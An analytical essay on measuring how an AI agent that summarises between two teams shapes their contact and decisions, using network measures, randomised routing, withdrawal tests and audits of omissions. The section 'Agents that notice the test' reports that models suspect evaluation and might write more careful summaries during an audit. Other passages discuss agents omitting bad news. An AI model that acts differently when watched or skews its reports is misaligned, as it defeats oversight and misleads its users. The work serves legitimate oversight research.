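**The time window.** A tie is defined by contact within a set period, and the length of that period affects which ties appear. *Effects of time window size and placement* (Krings, Karsai and colleagues, 2012) analyses six months of calls among 2.1 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator. About 30 days of records were enough to find 90 percent of the people, but finding 90 percent of the ties took 149 days. Most ties that appeared in the first week or so were strong ones inside close-knit clusters. The weaker ties, which tend to connect clusters, appeared later.

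This makes a short window risky for studying brokers. Suppose an agent links two teams whose only direct links are two pairs of friends, and each pair talks once every four weeks, in a week picked at random. The chance that a given week contains neither conversation is ¾ × ¾, or 56 percent. More than half of weekly maps would therefore show the agent as the only link between the teams, even though both pairs of friends were still in touch.

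Very long windows have the opposite fault, because they still count ties between people who have stopped talking. Krings and colleagues found that networks from consecutive periods resembled each other most when each period lasted about 30 days, and that holiday periods looked unusual. They don't think any one window gives the true network. *Moving with the Times* (2020), a study of the social network Gab, accordingly compares several windows instead of choosing one, which seems sensible for studies of offices too.

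**Unlogged conversations.** Logs miss conversations that people have at lunch, on the phone and in the side channels that some of Team Agent's users set up. They capture nearly all of an agent's exchanges, so they tend to exaggerate how much the teams need the agent. The main exception is an agent that uses a channel nobody approved. An analyst can ask a sample of staff whom they spoke to in the other team last month, add those ties, and report the agent's score with and without them. If the agent scores high only when those ties are left out, the teams never needed it much.

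### The measures

Degree is the number of ties a member has. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 when members $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 when they don't, then

$$\text{degree}(i) = \sum_{j} a_{ij}$$

Degree is the number of people an agent reaches, and it rises when somebody adds the agent to another channel. It does not depend on whether those people have other ways to reach each other.

Betweenness does. For every pair of other members $s$ and $t$, the analyst counts the shortest paths between them, $\sigma_{st}$, and the number of those that pass through the member in question, $\sigma_{st}(v)$. Betweenness is the sum of the shares:

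$$B(v) = \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The notation $s<t$ means that each pair counts once. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that a member lies on many of the shortest routes, but those routes may carry no traffic, and the formula ignores slightly longer routes that may be available.

The software package igraph gives Burt's constraint as

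$$C_i = \sum_{j}\Big(p_{ij} + \sum_{q\neq i,j} p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s contact that is with $j$. The second term adds the indirect contact that $i$ has with $j$ through each mutual acquaintance $q$. Constraint is high for someone with few contacts, or with contacts who all know each other. Burt's scores for the electronics managers are constraint multiplied by 100.

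The two measures capture different kinds of advantage for a broker. According to Burt (2015), betweenness counts the structural holes to which a person has exclusive access, whereas constraint measures how concentrated a person's ties are in redundant contacts. A person can have many separate contacts and still share each structural hole with several other brokers.

For each member, Gould and Fernandez's method counts the pairs of others that the member links and that have no direct tie, and sorts them into five broker roles. The counts distinguish an agent that mostly passes news within one team from one that carries it between teams, which a single betweenness score can't do. But they depend on which team the analyst assigns the agent to.

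The removal test shows which people stay connected without the agent. An analyst can switch the agent off for a while, or delete it from the map and count the pairs of people who no longer have any path between them. The count is a worst case because it assumes that people would form no new ties.

Different measures often rank different members highest. Li and colleagues applied several measures to 22,021 agents on Moltbook and found that the rankings reflected different kinds of prominence. An analyst who reports only one measure is therefore choosing which kind to look for.

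### Two teams and one agent

In this example, the four members of one team (A1 to A4) all talk to one another, as do the four members of another (B1 to B4). The only direct ties between the teams are two friendships, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. An agent has ties to all eight people.

There are 28 pairs of people, not counting the agent. Twelve are pairs of teammates, who have direct ties and never need the agent. The other 16 are cross-team pairs, and the agent's share of their shortest paths depends on whether a route through the friends is just as short.

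| Cross-team pairs | Number | Shortest paths | Agent's share of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two pairs of friends | 2 | The direct tie | 0 | 0 |
| A1 with B2, A2 with B1 | 2 | Three: through the agent, or through either of two friends | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| One person with a friend in the other team and one without, such as A1 with B3 | 8 | Two: through the agent or the friend | 1/2 | 4 |
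| Two people without such friends, such as A3 with B3 | 4 | One: through the agent | 1 | 4 |

The agent's betweenness is therefore 8.67 out of 28, or 0.31. Each of the four friends scores 1.33.

Suppose B2 lets the friendship lapse, and A1 and B1 later lose touch. With no direct ties left between the teams, the agent is on the only shortest path for each of the 16 cross-team pairs. Its betweenness is 16 out of 28, or 0.57, and the friends' scores have fallen to zero.

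For constraint, each $p_{ij}$ is 1/8 because the agent divides its contact equally among eight people. After both ties have lapsed, every person has four ties, three to teammates and one to the agent, so the indirect term for each contact is 3 × 1/8 × 1/4, or about 0.094. Adding the direct term of 0.125 gives 0.219, whose square is about 0.048, and the eight squares add up to a constraint of 0.383. Before the lapse, the direct and indirect terms add up to 0.2375 for each of the four friends and 0.206 for each of the other four people, which gives a constraint of 0.396.

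| | Both direct ties | One direct tie | No direct ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's degree | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent's betweenness | 8.67 of 28 (0.31) | 12 of 28 (0.43) | 16 of 28 (0.57) |
| Agent's constraint | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.383 |
| Cross-team pairs the agent links as a liaison | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-team pairs cut off by removing the agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The liaison count assumes that the agent belongs to neither team. It rises only from 14 to 16 because the agent gets full credit even where a friend could have carried the same message. If brokers who could carry the same message split the credit equally, the counts become 8.67, 12 and 16. These match the betweenness scores because everyone on this map is within two steps of everyone else.

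Constraint barely changes because 12 of the 14 ties among the agent's contacts are inside the teams, and those remain. The two that lapsed were the only ones that carried news between the teams, but the formula gives them no special weight.

In the removal test, taking out the agent disconnects none of the cross-team pairs until the last friendship ends, and then it disconnects all of them. The test therefore gives no early warning, which is a serious weakness if a company wants to act early. A simple improvement is to count how many direct ties would have to lapse before removing the agent separated the teams. That count starts at two, then falls to one and finally to zero as the friendships end. Measuring path length also helps. While both friendships last, removing the agent lengthens the route for only four of the 16 cross-team pairs, such as A3 and B3, who would need three steps instead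 of two.

The first row matters most for the fifth premise, that checks on permissions and resources miss the change. The agent has the same eight ties throughout. It hasn't joined any new channels, and a reviewer comparing its permissions before and after would find them identical. Even a complete log of the agent's own activity might look the same, because the change was in the contact between other people. To detect the change, the company has to collect data about ties that don't involve the agent.

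The example proves only that this can happen. It also doesn't show whether the support team believes what the agent tells it. That needs a separate test of whether decisions change.

### What does constraint measure?

The small change in constraint is partly specific to this example, but the measure also has a more general problem. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* (Johnson and Sasson, 2026) breaks the formula into seven terms. Three depend only on features of a member's own ties, such as their number and how evenly the member divides its activity among them. The other four depend on ties among the member's contacts, where structural holes would show up.

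They then simulated 84,080 networks of 5 to 400 members and calculated which terms made some members score higher than others. Differences in constraint came overwhelmingly from the members' own ties. In networks of more than 100 members where all ties were equally strong, the number of contacts alone accounted for about 110 percent of the variation. The figure can exceed 100 because some other terms vary in the opposite direction and partly offset it. The same was true of the two small networks around Robert and James that Burt used to explain the theory.

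A small example shows that constraint can depend more on how many contacts someone has than on whether they bridge a gap. Someone with four contacts who all know each other has a constraint of 0.766. Someone with eight contacts who all know each other scores 0.439, which is 0.33 lower, although neither person bridges a gap. The agent also has eight contacts but is the only link between two teams, and it scores 0.383, less than 0.06 lower again.

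Johnson and Sasson also repeated two published studies. In Burt's data on American industries, constraint correlated at 0.94 with an index of concentration that ignores ties among contacts. In data on investment banks, the correlation was 0.99. After they allowed for that index, banks with higher remaining constraint had a larger market share, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Burt's link between constraint and industry profits also lost statistical significance when they put back the small transactions Burt had filtered out.

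This weakens some of the evidence about human brokers. Burt's better-paid managers had low constraint, and they may have done well because they knew more people, whether or not those people knew each other. In *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, Johnson and Sasson did not reanalyse the data on those managers or take a position on whether the theory of structural holes is true. They advise including the number of contacts and the variation in tie strength in any analysis, and attributing to network structure only what those can't explain. The criticism doesn't affect Cook and Emerson's exchange experiment, which assigned positions directly and never used constraint.

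Constraint is probably best used as a supporting measure for an agent, since an agent that joins twenty channels will score low simply because it has many contacts.

### How the information travels

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, pointed out that betweenness, like every measure of centrality, assumes something about how traffic moves and gives the "wrong" answer for traffic that moves differently. Borgatti classified traffic by the routes it can take and by how it spreads.

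Betweenness suits a parcel that a courier sends by the shortest route. The parcel is in one place at a time, and whoever hands it on no longer has it. But an engineer who tells a colleague about a double charge still knows about it, can tell three more people at once, and may mention it to a friend in sales who happens to have lunch with someone in support. *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data* (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021) explains that betweenness also assumes that every pair exchanges the same amount, so in the example, A3 and B3 count as much as two people who can't do their jobs without each other.

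Several alternatives relax these assumptions. *Centrality in valued graphs* (Freeman, Borgatti and White, 1991) bases a version of betweenness on the largest possible flow between two members, using longer routes as well as the shortest. A route can carry only as much as its weakest tie. If A1 and B1 exchange two messages a week, a path through them adds little capacity, however much A1 talks to the rest of the team. Ordinary betweenness would count their tie the same as the agent's, which carries a hundred messages.

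Newman's *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* models information as moving at random from member to member until it reaches its target, and counts how much passes through each member on the way. On this measure, the agent in the example scores about 11.5 out of 28 with both direct ties in place and 18.4 without them. These scores are higher than the earlier ones because a message moving at random between two teammates sometimes goes through the agent. The agent's score still rises substantially when the direct ties lapse, so in this case the conclusion doesn't depend on information taking the shortest path. Abeltino and colleagues note that the calculation becomes slow for large networks.

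A broadcast needs a different measure. If the engineers post a notice that all of support reads, nobody stands between the two teams, so it is more useful to measure how long news takes to arrive. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* describes Borgatti's approach as measuring both how often traffic passes through a member and how long it takes to reach that member.

In practice, the wrong assumption matters more for judging individual members than for the overall ranking. Bockholt and Zweig compared standard betweenness with the routes people took on American flights, on London's transport network and in two online games. The rankings were similar overall, but some members moved a long way, including some near the top. Anchorage airport had high betweenness because almost every shortest route between Alaska and the rest of the country went through it, but few passengers made those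 journeys. Holborn station in London ranked below 100th on one map of the network but rose into the top ten when the researchers counted real trips, because the shortest-path calculation ignored the time passengers lose changing lines.

An agent could be like Anchorage if it is the only link between two departments that have nothing to tell each other. It could also be like Holborn, with a modest betweenness score but heavy use, because other routes are slower than they look. For example, a colleague who is one step away on the map may take two days to answer. These four datasets all concern travellers or players moving from place to place, so they can't show how well betweenness works for news that people copy and pass on.

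Companies can often count the real traffic, as Bockholt and Zweig did. An agent's logs may show which threads it read before writing a summary and who then opened the summary. Suppose the support team heard about 40 changes to the payments software last month, 34 from the agent and six from engineers. Those counts are more informative than a betweenness score, provided the analyst has also asked the team what it heard by phone.

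### Trends and comparisons

A fixed betweenness threshold can miss an agent that is the only link between two teams. For instance, a rule that any agent scoring above 0.6 needs a review would never apply in the two-team example. Twelve of the 28 pairs are teammates with direct ties, so the agent can score at most 0.57.

The score also depends on which people the analyst includes in the network. If the analyst adds 91 employees who have no contact with either team or the agent, the number of pairs rises from 28 to 4,851 and the agent's betweenness falls from 0.57 to 0.003, although the eight people who rely on the agent still rely on it as much as before.

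Thresholds taken from human networks may not suit networks of agents either. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found that the network on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, grew in much the same way as human ones, but attention was extremely unequal, fewer ties were mutual, and closely connected groups of three were rarer than expected. They compared parts of the network's structure with random networks in which each member kept the same number of ties, to show whether a pattern was more than a by-product of a few accounts having many ties.

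A trend avoids some of these problems if the analyst uses the same members, window and rules each time. A rise from 0.31 to 0.57 is informative even if neither number is on its own. Betweenness can rise because someone added the agent to more channels or because people stopped talking to each other, and an access check would detect only the first. It therefore helps to report the agent's own ties separately from the direct ties between teams.

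A trend alone can't show that the agent caused the change, because direct ties between departments lapse anyway, as they did among Burt's bankers. Yang, Teevan and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, faced a similar problem when they studied the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States. The pandemic sent nearly everyone home, but it also disrupted work in many other ways. They used employees who already worked remotely as a comparison, because the pandemic didn't change where those employees worked. *The future of information work* reports their finding that remote work cut the share of time employees spent with weak ties by 32 percent.

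The natural comparison for an agent is a person in the same role. A human coordinator who was the only link between two teams of four would also have a betweenness of 0.57, and many companies have relied on such people for years without concern. The important question is whether the network changes differently around the agent. Suppose two pairs of departments each start with ten direct ties, and an agent serves one pair while a coordinator serves the other. After a year, the agent's pair has six ties left and the coordinator's has eight. Staff turnover and other ordinary causes probably explain two of the four ties lost in the agent's pair, and the agent may explain the other two. If both pairs had fallen to six, there would be no reason to attribute the loss to the agent.

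The comparison is fairer if researchers assign the agent to departments at random. It also needs many more than two pairs, since a single resignation could account for a difference of two ties. Researchers need a survey as well as logs, because a coordinator does much of the job in person and by phone. With logs alone, the coordinator would look less central than the agent even if both passed on the same information.

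When a human coordinator goes on holiday, a company can see whether its teams find other ways to talk to each other. An AI agent works every day, so the company may have to plan a pause, or study what people did during an outage, to learn the same thing.

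## Measuring the effect on decisions

To measure an agent's realised influence, which is how much it changes its readers' beliefs or decisions, an analyst needs evidence about the decisions themselves. The analyst can use a map of contacts to decide where to look, but an agent can be the only link between two teams without changing anything they decide. The support manager may have made up her mind before the morning summary arrives, or she may skim it and ring an engineer. An agent can also have a low betweenness score, because many people in the two teams talk to each other, and still determine a decision if the person making it reads only the agent's summary.

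### From exposure to realised influence

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the difference between what members of a network could hear and what affects them. The members are language-model agents that discuss an unknown quantity, each starting with its own rough estimate. Earlier models of opinion in networks assumed that people take account of everything they hear, but in this one each agent has limited attention and takes in only part of what it could hear.

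Exposure, written $W_{ij}$, is the share of what reader $i$ receives that comes from source $j$. Social power, $\pi_j$, is the source's standing in the network, which is high if many members receive its messages, especially members who have high standing themselves. Multiplying the two gives the source's score, $s_{ij}$. Attention width, $\beta$, determines how strongly a reader concentrates on the sources with the highest scores. The realised influence of source $j$ on reader $i$ is

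$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}, \qquad s_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

The formula raises each source's score to the power 1/β, then divides the result by the sum of these results for all the reader's sources.

Suppose a support worker hears about payments from the agent and from one friend. The agent supplies 60 percent of what she reads and has twice her friend's social power, so its score is three times her friend's. If β is 1, the agent has 75 percent of the influence on her. If β is 0.5, the scores are squared and the agent has 90 percent. If β is 0.25, it has nearly 99 percent, although she still receives all of her friend's messages. If β is very large, the agent and the friend have almost equal influence.

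The group's final estimate is a weighted average of its members' first estimates. If $q_i$ is the weight of member $i$'s estimate, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

The effective number of opinions in a group is the number of equally weighted opinions whose average would be as reliable as the group's weighted average. For 100 members with equal weight, it is 100, but it falls to about 4 if one member has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally.

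Liu and colleagues prove that narrow attention can keep the effective sample size small, however large the group is. Suppose one member is everyone else's leading source and has a leading source of its own. If attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size can't exceed 8. As attention narrows further, the number approaches 2, because nearly all the weight ends up with that member and its leading source. How narrow attention has to be depends on how far ahead the leading sources are and how many sources each member has.

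When members spread their attention very widely, each member's weight is proportional to its number of ties. The map from the previous section has two teams of four, no direct ties between them, and an agent tied to all eight people. The agent has eight ties and each person has four, so the agent gets a fifth of the weight and the effective sample size is 8.3 out of a possible 9. If everyone attended almost entirely to the agent, the effective sample size would fall to about 2. The agent's betweenness is 0.57 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a group that pools what it knows from one that follows the agent.

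The researchers tested the idea with copies of a small language model. In one task, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and a confidently wrong agent had the most influential position. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden enemy, accuracy rose by 61 points. When the researchers removed the confidently wrong source, accuracy no longer collapsed when attention was narrow.

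Putting stronger agents at the centre can also help the group. In a third task, agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours' colours, and some ran on a stronger model than others. A group of 50 ended with about ten fewer clashes when the stronger agents were at the centre than when they were at the edge.

A company can't use the experiments to work out how narrow its employees' attention is. Liu and colleagues set the width themselves by choosing which messages each agent received, and every reader was an AI. In the mathematical model, members exchange single numbers, so the model can't represent a summary that mentions nine successful tests and leaves out the tenth. A company therefore has to test the effect of its own agent, which it can do in at least four ways.

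### Comparing originals with summaries

The easiest test doesn't interfere with anyone's work. A reviewer collects a month of the engineers' threads and the agent's summaries of them. People who haven't seen the summaries then divide the threads into separate points and note who made each point, what it was about and how much it mattered to the support team. The reviewer marks each point as present, missing or altered in the summaries, and compares the results across senders and topics.

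Suppose the threads contain 100 points that matter to support, 60 of them good news and 40 bad, and the agent leaves out 12 of the good points and 20 of the bad ones. The overall omission rate of 32 percent might seem reasonable for a short summary, but the agent has left out half of the bad news and only a fifth of the good.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) made a similar comparison for European Parliament debates, using summaries by five language models. It extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and checked it against the speech. Standard scoring methods are unsuitable because they can give high marks to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support. The models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate, represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and did better with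 left-of-centre parties. The difference between parties came mainly from omissions rather than distortions.

If Priya usually posts in the middle of long threads, the agent may therefore drop her points for that reason alone, without anyone intending it. The reviewer should compare her with colleagues who post at similar places in a thread before concluding that the agent is biased against her or against bad news.

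The main weakness of this test is that somebody has to judge which points mattered. A reviewer who knows that Friday's release went wrong will probably rate Priya's doubts as more important than they seemed on Wednesday, so it is better to collect the ratings before anyone knows the outcome. An AI judge would be quicker, but one built on the same model as the agent may be a weak check, as the agent-chain experiment suggested. The comparison also leaves out anything engineers said outside the channels the agent reads, and it doesn't show whether a fuller summary would have changed any decision.

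### Sending some items directly

A company can measure the agent's effect on decisions by letting some information bypass the agent. Suppose support managers must approve or reject a customer notice for each small change to the payments software. For each change, a program randomly sends the managers either the engineers' own message or only the agent's summary of it, at the same hour either way. The company then compares how often the managers approved a notice in each group. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of changes should otherwise be similar.

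Warnings about anything that could seriously harm customers, such as a double charge, should go directly to the managers every time, so the test can't measure the agent's effect on the items that matter most.

An experiment on shopping shows that this kind of influence can be measured. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products. Participants saw each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, with the order of the two randomised for each person. The researchers measured a source's influence as the change in people's ratings after they saw it. On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved ratings by an average of 0.64 points in the direction it favoured. Their estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when people saw the summary first and 0.4 when they saw the reviews first.

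Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful, even when the AI summary had influenced them more. So a company can't rely on asking managers how much the summaries affect them.

Random routing gives a biased estimate if managers change their habits as they get used to the agent. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examines this problem for tools that recommend a decision. Suppose the agent raises approvals by 4 percentage points when managers first use it, and by a further 8 once they rely on it for everything. If only half the items come through the agent, their reliance may grow only half as much. The experiment would then find an effect of 8 points, while the effect in normal use is 12. The experiment can also overestimate the effect, for example if managers tire of the agent's messages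 and start to ignore them.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, of which only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They recommend randomising people instead of single decisions, with some people starting or stopping using the tool at different times. Their method assumes that the tool doesn't change during the trial and gives one recommendation at a time. Most language models don't fit that description, but Wang and Baiocchi think the same concerns apply to them.

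Managers can also apply what they learn in one arm to the other. A manager who reads an engineer's own message on Monday may learn that "should be fine" means there is a problem, and read Tuesday's summary more sceptically. This would make the agent look less influential than it is. A comparison of approval rates would also miss changes that cancel out. If the summaries led managers to approve ten notices they would have rejected and reject ten they would have approved, the rate would stay the same. Asking an engineer to judge afterwards which decisions were right could help reveal such changes.

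### How many decisions the test needs

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the approval rates in the two arms, a standard approximation for the number of items needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, so an agent with no effect would trigger a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. To detect a change from 50 to 60 percent approval, the company needs about 385 items in each arm (7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01).

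| Change in approval rate | Items per arm | Time needed at 20 decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 76% | 50 | 5 weeks |
| 50% to 70% | 91 | 9 weeks |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 39 weeks |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 | 3 years |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many items. A team that makes 20 such decisions a week could detect a very large effect within a couple of months. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take three years, and the company would probably replace the model, the managers or both in that time.

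A small test that shows no effect is weak evidence that the agent is harmless. With 50 items in each arm, a real rise from 50 to 60 percent would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in six.

Randomising managers, as Wang and Baiocchi suggest, reduces the bias from changing habits but requires more data, because decisions by the same manager tend to be similar. If each manager makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.05, the company needs 1.95 times as many decisions (1 + 19 × 0.05). Each arm would need about 750 decisions from 38 managers, instead of 385 from about 20. Few companies have the 76 managers needed for both arms who all make the same kind of decision.

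Pooling results from many pairs of teams would help, provided the agent does similar work for all of them. A small team could also ask managers to rate their confidence in a release before and after they read the summary, as Wang and colleagues did with products. A rating on a scale usually contains more information than a yes or no, and each manager's second rating can be compared with their first. But a manager who has just written down an opinion may be reluctant to change it, or may read the summary more carefully than usual.

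A company can't run a randomised test on rare, important decisions. If it buys a competitor once in ten years, it has too few acquisitions to compare those made with and without the agent. It could give several directors the papers from a past purchase, some with the originals and some with the agent's summary, and compare their choices. But directors who remember how the purchase turned out would be poor subjects, and people decide somewhat differently when no money is at stake. For such decisions, the company will mostly have to compare summaries with originals and trace where the options came from.

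### Taking the agent away

In the removal test described earlier, an analyst deletes the agent from a map to see who would lose contact with whom. A company can withdraw the real agent to see how people respond. It chooses some pairs of teams at random, switches off their agent for perhaps four weeks and leaves it on for the other pairs. In both groups, it records what the teams decide, how long each decision takes and how often people contact the other team directly. It then turns the agent back on and checks whether the differences between the groups disappear.

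Decisions may get worse during the withdrawal because people no longer have the agent's help, or because they lost skills or contacts while they had it. Suppose managers who keep the agent make the right decision in 85 percent of cases, managers who have just lost it in 70 percent, and similar managers who never had it in 80 percent. Of the 15-point gap between the first two groups, only 5 points are the agent's improvement over never having had it. The other 10 arise because managers came to depend on it.

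Wang and Baiocchi define the "skilling effect" as the difference between losing a tool and never having had it. A negative value suggests that people have become worse at deciding alone. To measure the effect, they propose giving some people the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it on different dates. A trial with five periods would have ten such schedules, so it would need at least ten managers, preferably many more.

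A temporary withdrawal can understate the agent's influence if people just wait for it to return. Support staff who know it will be back in four weeks may save up their questions or postpone decisions. Not telling them the date would reduce this problem but would be harder to justify to the people who have to work without the agent. The first few days can exaggerate its influence, since any sudden change is disruptive. If the withdrawal falls in a quiet month, almost any arrangement will seem to work, so the company needs other teams for comparison.

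### Tracing who framed the options

Before a manager makes a decision, somebody has usually narrowed the options to a few. On Thursday morning, the payments agent might ask the support manager whether to email customers that day or on Friday, leaving out Priya's preferred option of waiting a week. A test that compares only how often the manager chose Thursday or Friday would not detect that omission.

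To find such cases, a reviewer takes a random sample of past decisions and lists the options still under consideration at the end. The reviewer traces each option back through messages, documents and meeting notes to its first appearance and records whether it came from a person or the agent. If the agent mentioned it first, the reviewer checks whether the agent had taken the idea from someone's thread. The reviewer also searches for options, such as waiting a week, that someone raised early but the manager never saw.

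Pettigrew used old documents in a similar way. Logs make the search easier than it was in the 1960s, but they don't record spoken conversations, so an agent can look like the source of an idea that two managers had already discussed. The agent is also fast and will often be first to write down an option that somebody would have proposed an hour later, so being first doesn't prove that it affected the decision.

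Choosing only decisions that went badly would bias the result further, because reviewers would find the agent's influence in failures and never look for it in successes. A random sample avoids this. Comparing the sample with similar decisions made before the organisation used the agent gives some idea of how often one person used to frame the options for everyone else.

### Agents that notice the test

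The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. It also reported that models often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网.

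Models that suspect a test don't necessarily behave differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's own audit connected this suspicion to an actual choice in 43 percent of transcripts of the same model. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's report about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

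A company can reduce the problem by using real work instead of invented cases. If a reviewer examines last month's summaries, the agent will have written them without knowing that anyone would check. With random routing, the agent can summarise every item as usual while a separate program decides who receives the summary. However, an embedded agent reads the channels where employees might discuss the test. If the support manager posts in the team chat that IT is about to audit the summaries, the agent may write more careful ones for a month. The people running the test should plan it somewhere the agent can't read.

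### When an effect is a bad sign

A useful coordinator also changes decisions. If the payments agent told support about the double charge, and the manager therefore held back the email, a test would find a large effect and customers would be better off. In the experiments in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), AI facilitators got groups to share more facts without increasing the number of messages that members sent. An analyst who treated every effect as a warning would wrongly flag facilitators like these.

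Asking people whether the agent helps is not enough to show how it affects their decisions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to allocate money to charities. Participants felt that an AI facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but the measured inequality in how much people contributed to the discussion did not consistently fall.

Chance will also produce some false alarms. A company that tests 40 pairs of teams at the 5 percent level should expect two alarms even if no agent has any effect, and has an 87 percent chance of at least one. Before it acts on an alarm, it should repeat the test with new decisions.

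There is no agreed threshold at which an agent's influence becomes undue, but some patterns are more worrying than others, such as omissions that mostly favour the same side. These are more worrying if the agent left out points readers had asked for, since an agent told to report only faults will omit good news just by following its instructions.

If managers approve 60 percent of notices after reading only the summary, but 50 percent when they also have the engineers' messages, the summary was probably leading them to decisions they would not have made with fuller information. If seeing the messages makes no difference, the summary may still be influencing them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which everyone saw the same search results and the AI summaries added no information, yet the summaries still influenced people's attitudes.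 Wang and colleagues found that customer reviews could displace an impression left by an AI summary, but their participants had only four short reviews to read, which is less work than checking forty threads.

An effect that nobody asked for is also a bad sign. Support asked for news of the engineers' work, so we would expect the news to affect what they tell customers. If the summaries also changed which engineers got credit for their work, or led support to stop inviting one of them to meetings, that would need an explanation. Unrequested effects can be harmless or even welcome, as when Google's Team Agent brought up a forgotten design document that a technical lead then approved. The two teams can usually judge this best, once someone has shown them the effect.

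The case is much stronger when these signs occur together. If the agent mostly omitted bad news, managers changed their minds when they saw the originals, and neither team had wanted cheerful summaries, it would be hard to describe the agent's influence as good coordination. The result still wouldn't show whose goals the influence served.

### What a high reading justifies

If the agent leaves out one kind of information, the most direct remedy is to change how it writes its summaries. Instructions alone may not work. When Cunningham and colleagues told models to give every speaker equal attention, the biases remained. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced the bias against speakers in the middle for every model they tested, but differences between parties and languages persisted. The payments agent could likewise summarise each engineer's messages separately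 before it writes the morning post, though this would take more computing time.

Links to the originals also take little effort to add, but they don't help with threads that the summary never mentions. Given the effect of order in the shopping experiment, a stronger safeguard for important decisions would be for the manager to read the most relevant original messages before the summary. Somebody other than the agent would have to choose those messages. If the reading takes her 15 extra minutes per release and there are four releases a week, it would add an hour to her week.

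Direct contact between the teams lets people hear about things the agent leaves out, but it takes more time. A weekly half-hour meeting for ten people takes about 250 working hours a year. Having one engineer and one member of support speak every Wednesday would take less time, but it would give those two people some of the agent's influence, and they may leave things out as well.

A company could also give each team's instance a separate memory, so that no single agent decides what passes between them. This is reasonable if the agent has been repeating things where it shouldn't, or if nobody can tell why it chooses what to share. But support would then lose the morning summary. If the company doesn't replace it with a meeting or another source, the two teams may know less about each other than when the agent was leaving things out.

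When several sources are available but everyone follows the same one, the company could limit that source's share of attention. Liu and colleagues propose an automatic rule for groups of AI agents. Each source has a price, $y_j$, which starts at 1 and reduces its influence on every reader:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}/y_j}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}/y_k}, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j \sum_i C_{ij}$$

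After each round, the rule multiplies a source's price by the total attention it received. Suppose ten readers each give 90 percent of their attention to one agent and divide the rest equally among nine other sources. The agent's total attention is 9, so its price rises from 1 to 9. Each other source's total is 1/9, so its price falls to 1/9. In the next round, all ten sources receive equal attention. Less regular networks need more rounds. In the task with 24 clues, the rule raised accuracy under narrow attention from 10 to 61 percent as the discussion went on. In Werewolf, which had fewer rounds, accuracy rose only from 5 to 18 percent.

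Equal shares are best only if all the sources are equally reliable. If the agent's errors have a quarter of the variance of a colleague's, its opinion should get four times the weight, and equal shares would lose much of that advantage. Liu and colleagues describe a version that aims for unequal shares, but it requires knowing how reliable each source is. People also can't follow such a formula. The nearest equivalent in an office might be requiring every proposal to cite at least two sources besides the agent, which would slow down routine decisions for little benefit.

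Most of these responses give people more information about one another, which can backfire when their incentives conflict. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran 1,080 sessions in which ten copies of a small language model played one of six games for 20 rounds. Each agent normally saw only its own history and an anonymous report on the group's last result. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see what another had done, varying the number from none to all 90 possible.

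More links tended to help, or made no difference, in the three games where copying others was good for the group. More links tended to hurt in the other three, where agents could profit from others' contributions or crowd into the same place. In one of these, each agent could keep its money or pay into a common fund. The group did best with no links, because agents who saw others contribute little did the same. Similarly, if ten teams shared one pool of engineers, a team that saw the others booking extra hours just in case might start doing so too.

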